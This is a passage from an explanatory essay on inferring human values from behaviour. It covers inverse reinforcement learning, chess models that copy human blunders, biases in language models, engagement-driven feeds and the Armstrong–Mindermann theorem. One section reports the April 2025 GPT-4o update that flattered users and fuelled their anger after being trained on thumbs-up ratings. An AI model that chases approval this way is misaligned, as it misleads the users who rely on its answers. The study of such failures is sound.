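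Sellers can use the same curve. In *Optimal design of lottery with cumulative prospect theory*, Akiyama, Obara and Kawase (2026) calculate the prizes and ticket price that would earn a seller the most from buyers who weigh probabilities this way. One of their example gambles loses 0.1 nine times out of ten, has a 0.5% chance of winning 10, and otherwise wins 0.1. It loses money on average, but the model predicts that a buyer with distorted weights will find it attractive. If sellers design lotteries this way, buyers' errors affect which tickets are offered, and a learner that assumes errors are random will treat the resulting sales as evidence of what people enjoy.

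### Copying a person and optimising for them

A system can also learn to behave like someone without inferring any values. It directly learns a policy, such as buying a ticket with 70% probability on a morning like this one. Over 100 such mornings, it would buy the commuter about 70 tickets. Each ticket costs her 85 cents on balance by her informed values, so the system would lose her about $59, as much as she was already losing.

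An optimiser infers from the record that a ticket is worth 85 cents more than it costs, then looks for the policy that collects the most value. If it assumes random slips, it will treat the buyer's 30 refusals as errors and buy a ticket every morning, losing her about $85. The loss may be far larger if it can buy more than one ticket a morning. The record doesn't show what a second ticket on the same morning would be worth to her. If the learned reward function gives every ticket the same value, the optimiser will spend whatever it has. With $1,000 it would buy 500 tickets and record a gain of about $420, but if each ticket really leaves her 85 cents worse off, she would lose that amount.

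The copier is safer for the commuter, but people want to infer values because copying has limits. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an online essay, points out that a system trained to imitate people can at best match them. Ambitious value learning aims to find out what people care about, so that a more capable system can serve them better than they could serve themselves. In replies to readers, the author adds that this requires a good model of the mistakes people make.

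Copying can also fail when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment with a simulated four-legged robot that lost the use of two legs after training. A system that had learned to imitate the original walk failed completely. Another system had learned a reward function that carried over to the new situation, and it developed a way to crawl.

Economists infer preferences for a similar reason. Denmark has long had some of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has rarely changed them much, so past sales are little help in predicting what Danes would do if the taxes fell. Gillingham and colleagues used the existing data to estimate what car owners value. They could then simulate other taxes and compare the results, which a model that only copied past behaviour could not have done. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on fuel could together leave most Danes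 better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

The largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Researchers used 110 million trips to infer what travellers want from a route, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. The method probably works here partly because most people know roughly how long their usual roads take. If drivers consistently misjudged a road, the system could treat their error as a preference, as it would with the lottery.

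*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) gives a condition under which a system that optimises a learned reward function is guaranteed to outperform the person it learned from. Roughly, the person's performance must leave enough room for improvement, and the error in the learned reward function must be small enough. The commuter could do better, since she loses about 59 cents a morning compared with never buying a ticket. But the learner that assumes her mistakes are random misjudges the value of each ticket by $1.69, so a more powerful optimiser would only find more ways to buy tickets.

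## AI systems that have learned human errors

Many AI systems that learn from people's moves, clicks and ratings have also learned people's mistakes. These mistakes are usually hard to count because nobody can mark the original behaviour right or wrong. Chess is an exception, because a strong chess program can grade any move and people have played billions of games online.

### Chess models that blunder like people

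Computers have clearly played better chess than any human since about 2005, so websites weaken them for human opponents, usually by limiting how far ahead they can search. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) found that this does not make them play like people. The researchers gave programs positions from real games and counted how often each program picked the move the human had played. Weakened versions of Stockfish, the leading chess program, picked it 33% to 41% of the time. Even the weakest versions agreed more often with good players than with poor ones.

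The researchers then built Maia, a neural network that learns from human games. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games from the website Lichess between players of similar strength, with ratings from 1100 to 1900. The average Lichess rating was 1525. Each version predicts the next move of a player at its level. The best version predicted nearly 53% of moves correctly, and each was most accurate for players near the level it was trained on. Training rewarded Maia for matching people's moves, whether or not those moves were good. If weak players usually lose a knight in some position, a version trained on their games will probably lose it too.

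McIlroy-Young and colleagues count a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Good moves are easier to predict than blunders, but Maia also predicted blunders better than Leela, a program of similar design that learned by playing against itself.

The researchers trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to blunder. Half of the test moves were blunders, so guessing would have been right half the time. The network was right 68% of the time when it had only the board, and 72% when it had the players' ratings and remaining time as well as the board. For positions that many players had reached, another network predicted with 77% accuracy whether more than a tenth of those players had blundered there. So blunders are partly predictable, and some positions lead many players to make them.

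Later models copy people more closely. *Maia-2* (2024) uses a single network for all skill levels, and its advantage over the original Maia is clearest in predicting errors and blunders. In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues report that Maia-3 predicted players' moves 57.1% of the time. Nobody expects a figure near 100%, because the same player doesn't always make the same move in the same position, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out.

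Some of the errors depend on how much time a player has left. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a network that also learns from this information. It predicts moves more accurately than Maia-3, by 1.3 percentage points overall and by 4.9 points when a player has almost run out of time. The comparison is a little unfair because Maia-3 never trained on moves made in time trouble. But shuffling the clock times given to the new network removed most of its 4.9-point advantage. A learner that saw only the moves might attribute a hurried player's mistakes to a lack of skill or to unusual preferences.

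Maia has also learned some habits that chess writers regard as typically human. People tend to overlook quiet moves in favour of captures and checks, and *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that Maia does too. Maia also plays fewer moves on the edges of the board than Leela does. But it does not seem to share people's supposed reluctance to move pieces backwards, so a model that matches a person's moves more than half the time may not learn every bias.

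### Why pooling removes some errors and keeps others

A system that copies many chess players can play better than any of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a network on transcripts of games between players rated at most 1000. The network played at about 1500. Another network, trained on players rated up to 1300, also reached about 1500, but one trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues call it "transcendence" when a model outperforms everyone it learned from.

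The improvement depends on how the network picks its moves. Training teaches it how often players make each move. If it plays each move as often as they do, it performs like a player drawn at random from the crowd, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it can't do better on average than the best person in that crowd. But engineers can lower a setting called the temperature. The usual method raises each move's probability to the power of 1 ÷ temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature near zero, the network almost always plays the most popular move, as if the players had voted.

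Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, and 10% choose each of six bad moves. Most players get this position wrong, but the best move still wins the vote. In another position, 60% of players grab a pawn that looks free but loses the game, so the losing move wins the vote even though 40% see the trap.

| Chance that the network plays the best move | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature near 0 |
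|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes scattered over six moves | 40% | 73% | 100% |
| Most players make the same mistake | 40% | 31% | 0% |

Pooling therefore removes scattered errors and makes widely shared ones worse.

In the real experiment, scattered errors seem to have been common among weak players. When the temperature was lowered from 1 to nearly zero, the network trained on players rated up to 1000 chose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time, up from 23%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by about two percentage points on average, with much larger gains in a few positions, where it probably avoided a blunder.

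Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third network failed to improve because its players were too much alike. In positions common enough to compare, the games of players rated up to 1500 varied less than those of weaker players. Random slips may roughly account for the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not for the difference between 1500 and 2000. Most games by players rated 1500 lack what a player rated 2000 knows, so a vote among their moves can't supply that knowledge.

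*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the removal of scattered errors "skill denoising". It distinguishes this from two other ways a model can outperform its teachers: learning which teacher to follow on each subject, and combining what they know to answer a question that none of them could. In the simplest case of learning from specialists, each specialist knows one area and guesses at random elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low temperature works here too, because the random guesses spread out and leave the specialist's answer as the most common. This can fail if the teachers who don't know the answer all make the same wrong guess, because that guess can then be more common than the specialist's answer.

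A low temperature would harm the commuter who buys a lottery ticket on 70 mornings in 100. With the temperature near zero, a system that copied her would buy a ticket every morning. She would lose as much money as with an optimiser that treats the mornings she doesn't buy one as mistakes. Pooling her record with those of other commuters would help only if most of them knew the odds.

### Biases in language models

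Language models learn from text by millions of people, so they may lose the errors that vary from person to person and keep the ones most people share. Psychologists have catalogued many of these shared errors as cognitive biases. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. To test a model for anchoring, researchers ask what percentage of a budget it would allocate to some purpose, then ask again after mentioning 74%. If the second answer is higher, the model has shown the bias.

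Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, examined which stage of training produces such biases. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict large amounts of text, then finetune it on examples of instructions and good responses. The researchers finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, three times on each of two sets of instructions, and tested all the resulting models for 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had similar patterns of bias even when their instructions differed, and were more alike than models that shared only their instructions. The researchers found the same result in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had finetuned.

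These results suggest that biases come mainly from pretraining, but not that they all come from human error. OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in training text. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, lists network design as one source of bias, alongside biased text and biased human raters. For example, many models process text strictly from left to right, which can make the order of the options matter more than it should. The biases also do not always match human ones in direction. One test measures whether a model judges an argument by how believable its conclusion is, on a scale where +1 is the strongest human-like bias. T5 scored +0.50 after its original instruction training, while OLMo scored −0.32, a bias in the opposite direction to people's.

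All four of these models are small and old by the standards of 2026. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven newer models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.1, on six biases. Only anchoring appeared in the human direction. Four of the other five biases leaned the opposite way in every model. With only five scenarios per bias, however, this reversal was statistically reliable only for framing (the effect of describing the same option as a gain or a loss). Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably reduce the biases. Telling them to restate every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

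Language models absorb at most some of the errors that people share. This matters to anyone who hopes to use a language model in place of people to estimate how people go wrong, because the model may make different mistakes.

Language models can also make mistakes when inferring what people want. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 about two imaginary currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. They told the models that people "prefer 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas", and gave similar examples with larger sums. Anyone who likes money would take the twelve, so these choices do not show that people like Tenits. When the researchers offered the models a choice between a lottery and a sure sum, both models favoured sure sums in the currency that people had supposedly preferred. They seem to have treated the choices as a sign of liking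 the currency, without accounting for the amounts on offer. A learner using the noisy-rational formula would at least have taken those amounts into account.

In another study, Yechiam and Tarabeih gave the models scientific papers on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The models' choices showed loss aversion even when the text described it as a bias, and became more loss-averse when a paper reported a stronger effect. However, the researchers had told the models to answer using only the information provided, which could reasonably be taken as a request to imitate the people in the paper.

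### What clicks teach a feed

Social media companies learn from what people click on and how long they stay. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain how this can go wrong even if a company wants to please its users. In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a deliberate self. The impulsive self acts faster, so if the next post appeals to it, the user carries on before the deliberate self can decide, much as people reach for another crisp when they meant to stop. If the post doesn't appeal to the impulsive self, the deliberate self decides whether to stay, knowing that the impulsive self may take over again.

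Suppose a woman opens an app to read a message from her sister. Reading it is worth 10 to her deliberate self. After that she would rather go to bed, and each further post she looks at subtracts 1 from that value. If each new post has a 50% chance of tempting her impulsive self to look, she will see one extra post on average, for a net value of 9. The company now makes its posts more tempting.

| Chance that a post hooks her | Extra posts she sees, on average | Value of the visit to her deliberate self |
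|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 9 |
| 90% | 9 | 1 |
| 95% | 19 | −9 |

At 95%, her deliberate self can foresee what will happen and would rather not open the app at all, and the company might notice that she had gone. But at 90%, she keeps coming back and sees five times as many posts as before, counting her sister's message, while getting a ninth of the benefit.

The company could also have increased her use by finding posts she would rather read than go to bed. This would have made her better off, but she would have seen more posts in either case. Companies often test changes by showing two versions of an app to different users and comparing what they do. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that it is hard to tell a more useful app from a more tempting one, even with detailed tests of this kind.

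The model measures a user's welfare by the judgment of the deliberate self. A critic could reply that the impulsive self's enjoyment should also count. The phone users who set limits on their own apps seem to have sided with the deliberate self, at least when they set the limits.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for a similar gap on Twitter, where an algorithm ranked posts by how likely users were to engage with them. The researchers compared its selections with a feed that showed the newest posts first, and asked users what they thought. The algorithm showed more emotional posts and more posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them.

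People may understate how much they enjoy an angry post, so their answers don't prove that reading it was a mistake. But the algorithm was meant to show people what they wanted to see, and users' own answers suggested that it did this no better for political posts than sorting by time. Milli and colleagues also explored ranking posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more posts that agreed with views they already held. This ranking might therefore also be bad for readers who would benefit from hearing the other side's arguments.

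### Thumbs up for flattery

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update caused the model to flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and had begun to withdraw it by the following Monday.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which measure such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures, so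 we don't know how much of the flattery came from the ratings and how much from the other changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone.

User approval misled OpenAI again when it tested the update. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users. A larger trial would probably not have helped, because the trial users presumably liked agreeable answers for the same reasons as the users whose ratings were used in training. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to hold back future models over such problems even if the ratings looked good.

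*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a controlled study of flattery, whereas the GPT-4o update was not an experiment on flattery alone. Participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI system that was either flattering or not. The table gives the effect of flattery in points on the study's rating scales, adjusted for participants' background, personality and attitude to AI.

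| What participants rated | Effect of flattery |
|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +1.06 |
| Quality of the AI's responses | +0.38 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.51 |
| Trust in the AI's performance | +0.30 |
| Moral trust in the AI | +0.31 |
| Likelihood of trying to repair the conflict | −0.51 |

The study assigned flattery at random, so both groups should have been in the right about equally often. Their opinions of themselves differed by a whole point, so at least one group must have been misjudging its quarrels. The study measured what people intended to do about the conflict, which may differ from what they did.

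The results also suggest why people rate flattery highly. If flattery makes someone more certain that she was right, she will think it was good advice. Her rating can't correct the misjudgment that the flattery encouraged, because it depends on that misjudgment. She also rates the answer before she knows how the quarrel will end, and might rate it differently a month later.

A slight preference for flattery among raters is enough to influence training. Suppose raters pick a flattering answer over a frank one 55 times out of 100. The formula for reward models then scores the flattering answer higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. A chat model trained against this score can gain the extra 0.2 on every answer where flattery is possible, even though raters preferred the frank answer almost half the time. Engineers can try to correct for raters' biases, but only for those they know about.

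Ratings are still useful for many purposes. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and users are good judges of whether a recipe worked or a joke was funny. Ratings are least reliable when the user is wrong about what she is asking.

### Where a program can check the answer

AI systems can go far beyond human ability in some areas when they learn from results instead of human choices. In chess, each version of Maia learned from 12 million human games and plays like an amateur. Leela starts out making random moves, and 12 million games against itself are enough to make it stronger than any human. It learns from who won, so it doesn't favor a bad move just because the move is popular.

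Differences in network design don't explain this. Monroe and colleagues used the same basic design for Maia-3, which copies people, and for a new version of Leela, which they trained on games Leela had played against itself. The design raised Leela's rating by more than 100 points, and Leela went on to beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments.

Even a network that copies human blunders may contain the knowledge needed to avoid them. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied positions where Maia-2 blunders when imitating a weak player but finds the best move when imitating a strong one. They trained simple classifiers to read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal state. The classifiers were about 96% accurate whichever level of player Maia-2 was imitating, so the network's internal state still contained information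 about threats that its moves failed to address. The researchers then retrained only the final layer to pick the best move. In new positions of the same kind, the network's success rate at the weakest level rose from 14% to 83%. This retraining required the best move for each training position, which a chess engine could supply.

Mathematics and programming also allow this kind of training. A system writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The system may have begun by imitating people's work, errors included, but attempts that repeat those errors fail the check. The system can also find valid proofs that no human has thought of, and the check will accept them. Kraishan notes that longer reasoning has improved performance in mathematics and coding, but it did not reduce bias in his scenarios about management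 decisions.

A computer can check a formal proof without any information about what people want, because each line must either be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. People's wishes do affect which theorems are worth proving. Those wishes matter more in programming, where code that passes every test may still be useless if the person who wrote the tests misunderstood what the users needed.

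A good life has no comparable set of rules. If an AI persuades the smoker to quit, he will probably live longer, but he may also miss his cigarettes every day for years. Doctors can measure the first effect and psychologists can try to measure the second, but their measurements don't show how to weigh one against the other. Theories of well-being differ on this, and he can't live his life twice to compare. A company could choose a measure, such as how happy people say they are after six months, and train a system to increase it. The system might become extremely good at this, but its training wouldn't test whether the company had picked the right measure. OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings were a measure of this kind, and the model got better at earning them.

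Chess programs depend on a similar assumption about what people want. If a father lets his young daughter capture his queen, Stockfish counts the move as a blunder because it evaluates every move as an attempt to win. Nearly everyone who plays a rated game online is trying to win, so chess is a convenient place to study mistakes.

An AI system that is good at arithmetic can easily catch some everyday mistakes. It can show an employee that her health plan costs more than another whatever happens to her health. It can also show a commuter that her $2 lottery ticket pays back $1 on average, even if every ticket buyer it learned from believed otherwise. But it can't calculate whether her daydreams about winning are worth the $1 she loses on average.

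## Why complete knowledge of behaviour does not reveal values

The learners described so far have had data on only part of what people do. The record of the commuter who buys lottery tickets covers 100 mornings at a kiosk and doesn't show how she would behave in other circumstances. Even a complete record of how she would behave in every circumstance would not show what she values.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has posed a puzzle called the easy goal inference problem. It assumes a computer with unlimited speed and memory, and a table that lists what a person would do after every possible sequence of experiences. The task is to work out from the table, even roughly, what the person wants. The problem is called "easy" because it removes every practical obstacle to learning about the person. Christiano still thinks it is far from solved, and that it would be very hard even if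 the person were making fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

### A table of everything a person would do

The commuter's table would also cover situations that the 100 mornings left out. Some rows describe what she does after someone explains the odds to her, when she buys a ticket on 30 mornings in 100 instead of 70. Other rows describe what she does when she is drunk, when an advertisement has convinced her that she is due a win, or when a hypnotist has told her to buy every ticket in the shop. The table doesn't show that the explanation improves her choices or that the hypnosis interferes with them. We trust the rows that follow the explanation to show what she values because we add a reasonable assumption of our own, that people choose better when their beliefs are true.

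A reader of *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, gives a starker example. Most people never try heroin, but if they did, they would probably behave as though they wanted more. The drug may distort their choices, or people may want heroin all along and avoid it by mistake. Both explanations can predict the same behaviour in every situation, but an AI that accepted the second would start handing out heroin.

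Researchers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate. Christiano argues that this can't solve the problem, because a perfectly accurate model of a person is only good for imitating them. To do better than the commuter, a system has to know which parts of her behaviour to disregard, and it can learn that only from an error model. He therefore calls the error model "the main affair".

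He also doubts that anyone can write down a good error model. People's decisions come from many messy processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, so describing how those decisions depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is probably no easier than describing all human behaviour. If someone found a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, he thinks it would most likely be something like reproductive success, which is not what value learning is meant to find. Cognitive scientists might also find that the question has no well-defined answer.

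Christiano accepts that simple error models work for narrow tasks like driving across town, where people's mistakes are small and roughly random. But he doesn't expect them to work for designing a city, running a company or setting government policy, where decisions have much wider consequences.

### Splitting behaviour into values and planning

Some ambiguity remains even if a person never makes mistakes. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to all of them, leaves the best policy unchanged. Adding rewards that cancel out can also leave it unchanged. For example, if a driver gains five extra points whenever she enters a town and loses five whenever she leaves it, any trip that starts and ends outside the town scores the same as before, so she has no reason to drive differently. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, in general, an expert's behaviour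 determines the reward function only up to changes of this kind. This holds even if the learner knows how patient the expert is and what follows from each action. If the learner must also infer the person's patience and beliefs, behaviour narrows down the reward function even less, as Rawat and Rust explain.

These ambiguities are fairly mild. Rescaled rewards rank the options in the same order, and watching a perfect chooser in enough different environments can remove most of the remaining doubt. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a more serious ambiguity appears when people make mistakes.

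In the model, a policy specifies one action for each situation, and every reward lies between −1 and 1. The planner is a function that turns any reward function into a policy, and it represents all of a person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with a person if the planner turns that reward function into exactly the policy the person follows. The learner already knows the whole policy and how the world responds to each action, so it can learn nothing more by watching. Its remaining task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

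Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that makes them compatible. Their proof uses a planner that ignores its reward function and always produces the observed policy, so any reward function is consistent with the behaviour.

For example, on a single morning at the kiosk, either the ticket or the money is better for the commuter. With two possible reward functions and two possible actions, there are only four planners.

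| Planner | What she does if the ticket is better for her | What she does if the money is better for her |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better option | Buys | Walks past |
| Picks the worse option | Walks past | Buys |
| Always buys | Buys | Buys |
| Never buys | Walks past | Walks past |

Suppose she buys the ticket. This rules out four of the eight combinations. The ticket is better for her in two of the remaining four, and the money is better in the other two. A learner that began by assigning equal probability to all eight would therefore still consider the ticket and the money equally likely to be better for her. If it had instead begun with a 90% probability that she picks the better option and a 10% probability that she picks the worse one, it would now assign a 90% probability to the ticket being better for her. In that case, her purchase is informative only because of what the learner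 already assumed about her planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann see their theorem as a case of an older problem in philosophy. David Hume argued that facts about how things are never imply how they ought to be without a further premise. In the theorem, the facts are about behaviour and the missing premise is about the planner.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a related result about records of past behaviour. If two possible worlds would produce the same record but a different action is best in each, a procedure that uses only the record behaves the same way in both. Its chances of picking the best action in each world therefore add up to at most one, so in at least one world it will be wrong at least half the time, however long the record is. According to the paper, an experiment or a reliable statement of preference could tell the worlds apart.

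An experiment would not help in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, because the complete policy already includes the person's response to every experiment. It also includes everything the person would say. If the commuter says she wants to stop buying tickets, the learner can predict that statement, but it has to assume she is right about herself to use the statement as evidence of her values.

### How much a wrong guess could cost

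If the AI guesses the person's reward function wrong, the loss can be large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. For any policy an AI follows, there is some reward function under which its formal regret is at least half the worst possible for any policy and any reward function. Since every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour, the AI can't rule this one out.

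Every reward function has a negative, which turns each gain into an equal loss. A policy's formal regret under the original function is its distance from the best policy, and its formal regret under the negative is its distance from the worst. These distances add up to the whole gap between best and worst, so at least one of them is half the gap or more. Applying this to the reward function with the widest gap gives the bound.

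Suppose a helper decides for the commuter one morning, and the better option is worth 1 to her and the worse one −1. A helper that always buys, or never buys, could choose wrongly and leave her 2 worse off than the right choice would. A helper that tosses a coin leaves her 1 worse off on average, whichever option is better. Without any assumption about her planner, no strategy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

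This is a worst-case result, and one could reasonably object that most of these reward functions are absurd. Scientists deal with absurd hypotheses by preferring simple ones, so the obvious next step is to do the same here.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Occam's razor is the preference for simple explanations. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong illustrates it with a joke theory of physics in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could refute this theory without also refuting general relativity. Physicists leave out the angels because they complicate the theory, but keeping them would do no practical harm, since the predictions are the same. Rival theories of what a person values can also make identical predictions about that person's behaviour, but it matters which one an AI picks,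 because it may act very differently depending on the choice.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. A learner that uses this measure typically halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit needed to write it down. They describe three explanations that are compatible with any policy and are among the simplest available. For the commuter, these would be as follows.

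| Explanation | Her reward function | Her planner | What an AI serving this reward function would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| She values nothing and acts by rote | 0 for everything | Produces her policy whatever she values | Anything, since nothing matters to her |
| She values doing exactly what she does | 1 for her usual action, 0 for any other | Picks the highest immediate reward | Keep her doing what she does now |
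| She hates what she does and always does the reverse of what she wants | −1 for her usual action, 0 for any other | Picks the lowest immediate reward | Make her do anything else |

These explanations cover everything in her table, from the tickets to how she treats her children. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives a similar example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. This person may like apples more than oranges, but a reward function that gives one point for buying exactly ten apples and then two oranges fits the purchases just as well.

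These explanations are so short because they add little to the shortest program for the commuter's policy. Suppose that program is a billion bits long. Turning it into the "by rote" explanation requires adding a reward function of zero and an instruction to ignore it, which might take a hundred bits. The other two explanations need only slightly more.

No compatible explanation can be much shorter than a billion bits. Running a compatible planner on its reward function produces the policy, and the instruction to do this is short. If some explanation took only 900 million bits, adding this instruction would give a program for her policy shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible. So the three explanations are all within a few hundred bits of the shortest possible one.

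Simplicity also does little to distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. If we take a correct account of the commuter's values and how she pursues them, and put a minus sign in front of both, the new account is barely more complex and predicts exactly the same behaviour. Its reward function is the reverse of her values, but its planner pursues the reverse of whatever reward function it receives. An AI that accepted this account would try to give her what she least wants.

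Two minus signs take only a few bits, but even a few bits matter under a strict simplicity rule, because ten extra bits make an explanation about a thousand times less likely. However, the rule favours whichever version is shorter in the programming language the learner happens to use, and that version is not guaranteed to be correct.

Other kinds of simplicity don't help much. Some researchers count a program's running time as well as its length, but acting by rote takes no longer than following the policy itself. Limiting only the reward function's complexity would not exclude the explanation by rote, which has the simplest possible reward function, and limiting only the planner's complexity would not exclude the other two. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would still allow mixtures, such as one in which the commuter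 acts by rote in half of all situations and values exactly what she does in the other half.

### What is proved and what is argued

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any policy. They also prove that the three odd explanations are close to the shortest possible, and that reversing both signs changes the length very little, but these two results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation of the commuter is written "0" and everything else takes billions of bits. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring short programs for a few basic operations, like reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list, but they admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Even if such a language were allowed, it would not be much use in practice, because its designer would already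 need to know the sensible explanation.

They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the odd ones. They need the conjecture because if the sensible explanation were the shortest, a learner that preferred short explanations might find it. Proving it would be hard because it would require a precise definition of "sensible", which would probably solve the whole problem. They use the word to mean compatible with human judgements about rationality, and offer three arguments for the conjecture.

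One argument is that these judgements contain a lot of detail. In an experiment on anchoring by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. An explanation has to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

People also disagree about what is irrational, so any explanation of their behaviour must rely on a disputed view of rationality. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour in a 1984 study by Miller. People within one culture disagree too. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. This combination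 breaks a standard axiom of rational choice. Participants in a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of survey questions can also change how people describe their own values.

The last argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that extracts values from behaviour, and have not found one.

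The evidence of disagreement is perhaps the most useful of the three, because an explanation that favours one side needs information that the policy doesn't contain. Including answers to 30 independent yes-or-no questions about what counts as a mistake could add 30 bits to the explanation, making it about a billion times less likely under a strict simplicity rule. But disagreement about hard cases doesn't show that people need much information to agree on easy ones. The long search for a rule is only weak evidence against a simple one, since physicists also searched for centuries before they found general relativity.

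The conjecture could fail if human behaviour really is the product of values and a way of pursuing them. The shortest program for the commuter's policy might then contain both, in separate parts. The explanation by rote would have to include that program too, so it would be slightly longer than the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about detail would then fail, because a sensible explanation can be enormously complicated and still be the shortest when the odd explanations must reproduce all the same behaviour. But the brain may contain no such clean division, and then any division would need extra information to specify it.

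NIPS published *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) and put its peer reviews online. One reviewer pointed out that the bound on formal regret was not really new, and that an earlier draft assumed the complexity of the sensible explanation without justifying it. That reviewer found the reply convincing and raised the paper's score. Another reviewer complained that the paper was about human behaviour but contained no experiment with people.

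*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites the main result as establishing that nobody can infer people's preferences from their behaviour alone.

### How many assumptions would be enough

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about a person's values or rationality that no observation of their behaviour could establish. Examples are "people usually prefer what they choose" and "the effect of social security numbers on prices is a mistake". They hope that a few of these, together with enough data, will be sufficient. Others disagree about how many are needed.

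In an exchange on LessWrong, a reader argued that obvious assumptions would mostly solve the problem of inferring values from behaviour. He had picked up a knife in his kitchen that morning and could have made a sandwich or stabbed himself. He made a sandwich, which he said ruled out any explanation on which he wanted to stab himself or didn't care either way. Many such examples would presumably eliminate most of the dangerous explanations. He also thought the theorem showed less than it seemed to, because one constraint's failure to solve a problem doesn't mean that every other constraint will fail.

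Armstrong replied that each odd explanation is easy to exclude, but that many others are also shorter than the sensible one. Anyone who added enough examples to exclude them all would have specified the answer by hand. Neither could settle the question, because it depends on how well a learner would generalise from the examples. But they agreed that the examples have to come from someone who already knows that making the sandwich was the better choice.

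*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests a more systematic assumption, that people make good use of limited time and thinking power. It argues that this may avoid the problem, whereas a preference for simplicity does not. Under this assumption, it is hard to believe that the commuter always does the reverse of what she wants, since she would have to work out the best action each time to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann are more doubtful, because they think redefining people's biases as efficient would be extremely difficult in practice and would assume that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

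### People read each other every day

The theorem seems to conflict with ordinary experience, since we usually know what a friend wants when she reaches for her coat. Evans and colleagues tested this kind of inference by showing people the choices of an imaginary agent who went to a doughnut shop more often than anywhere else. The participants considered how he seemed to plan when working out what he preferred, rather than simply concluding that he valued doughnuts most.

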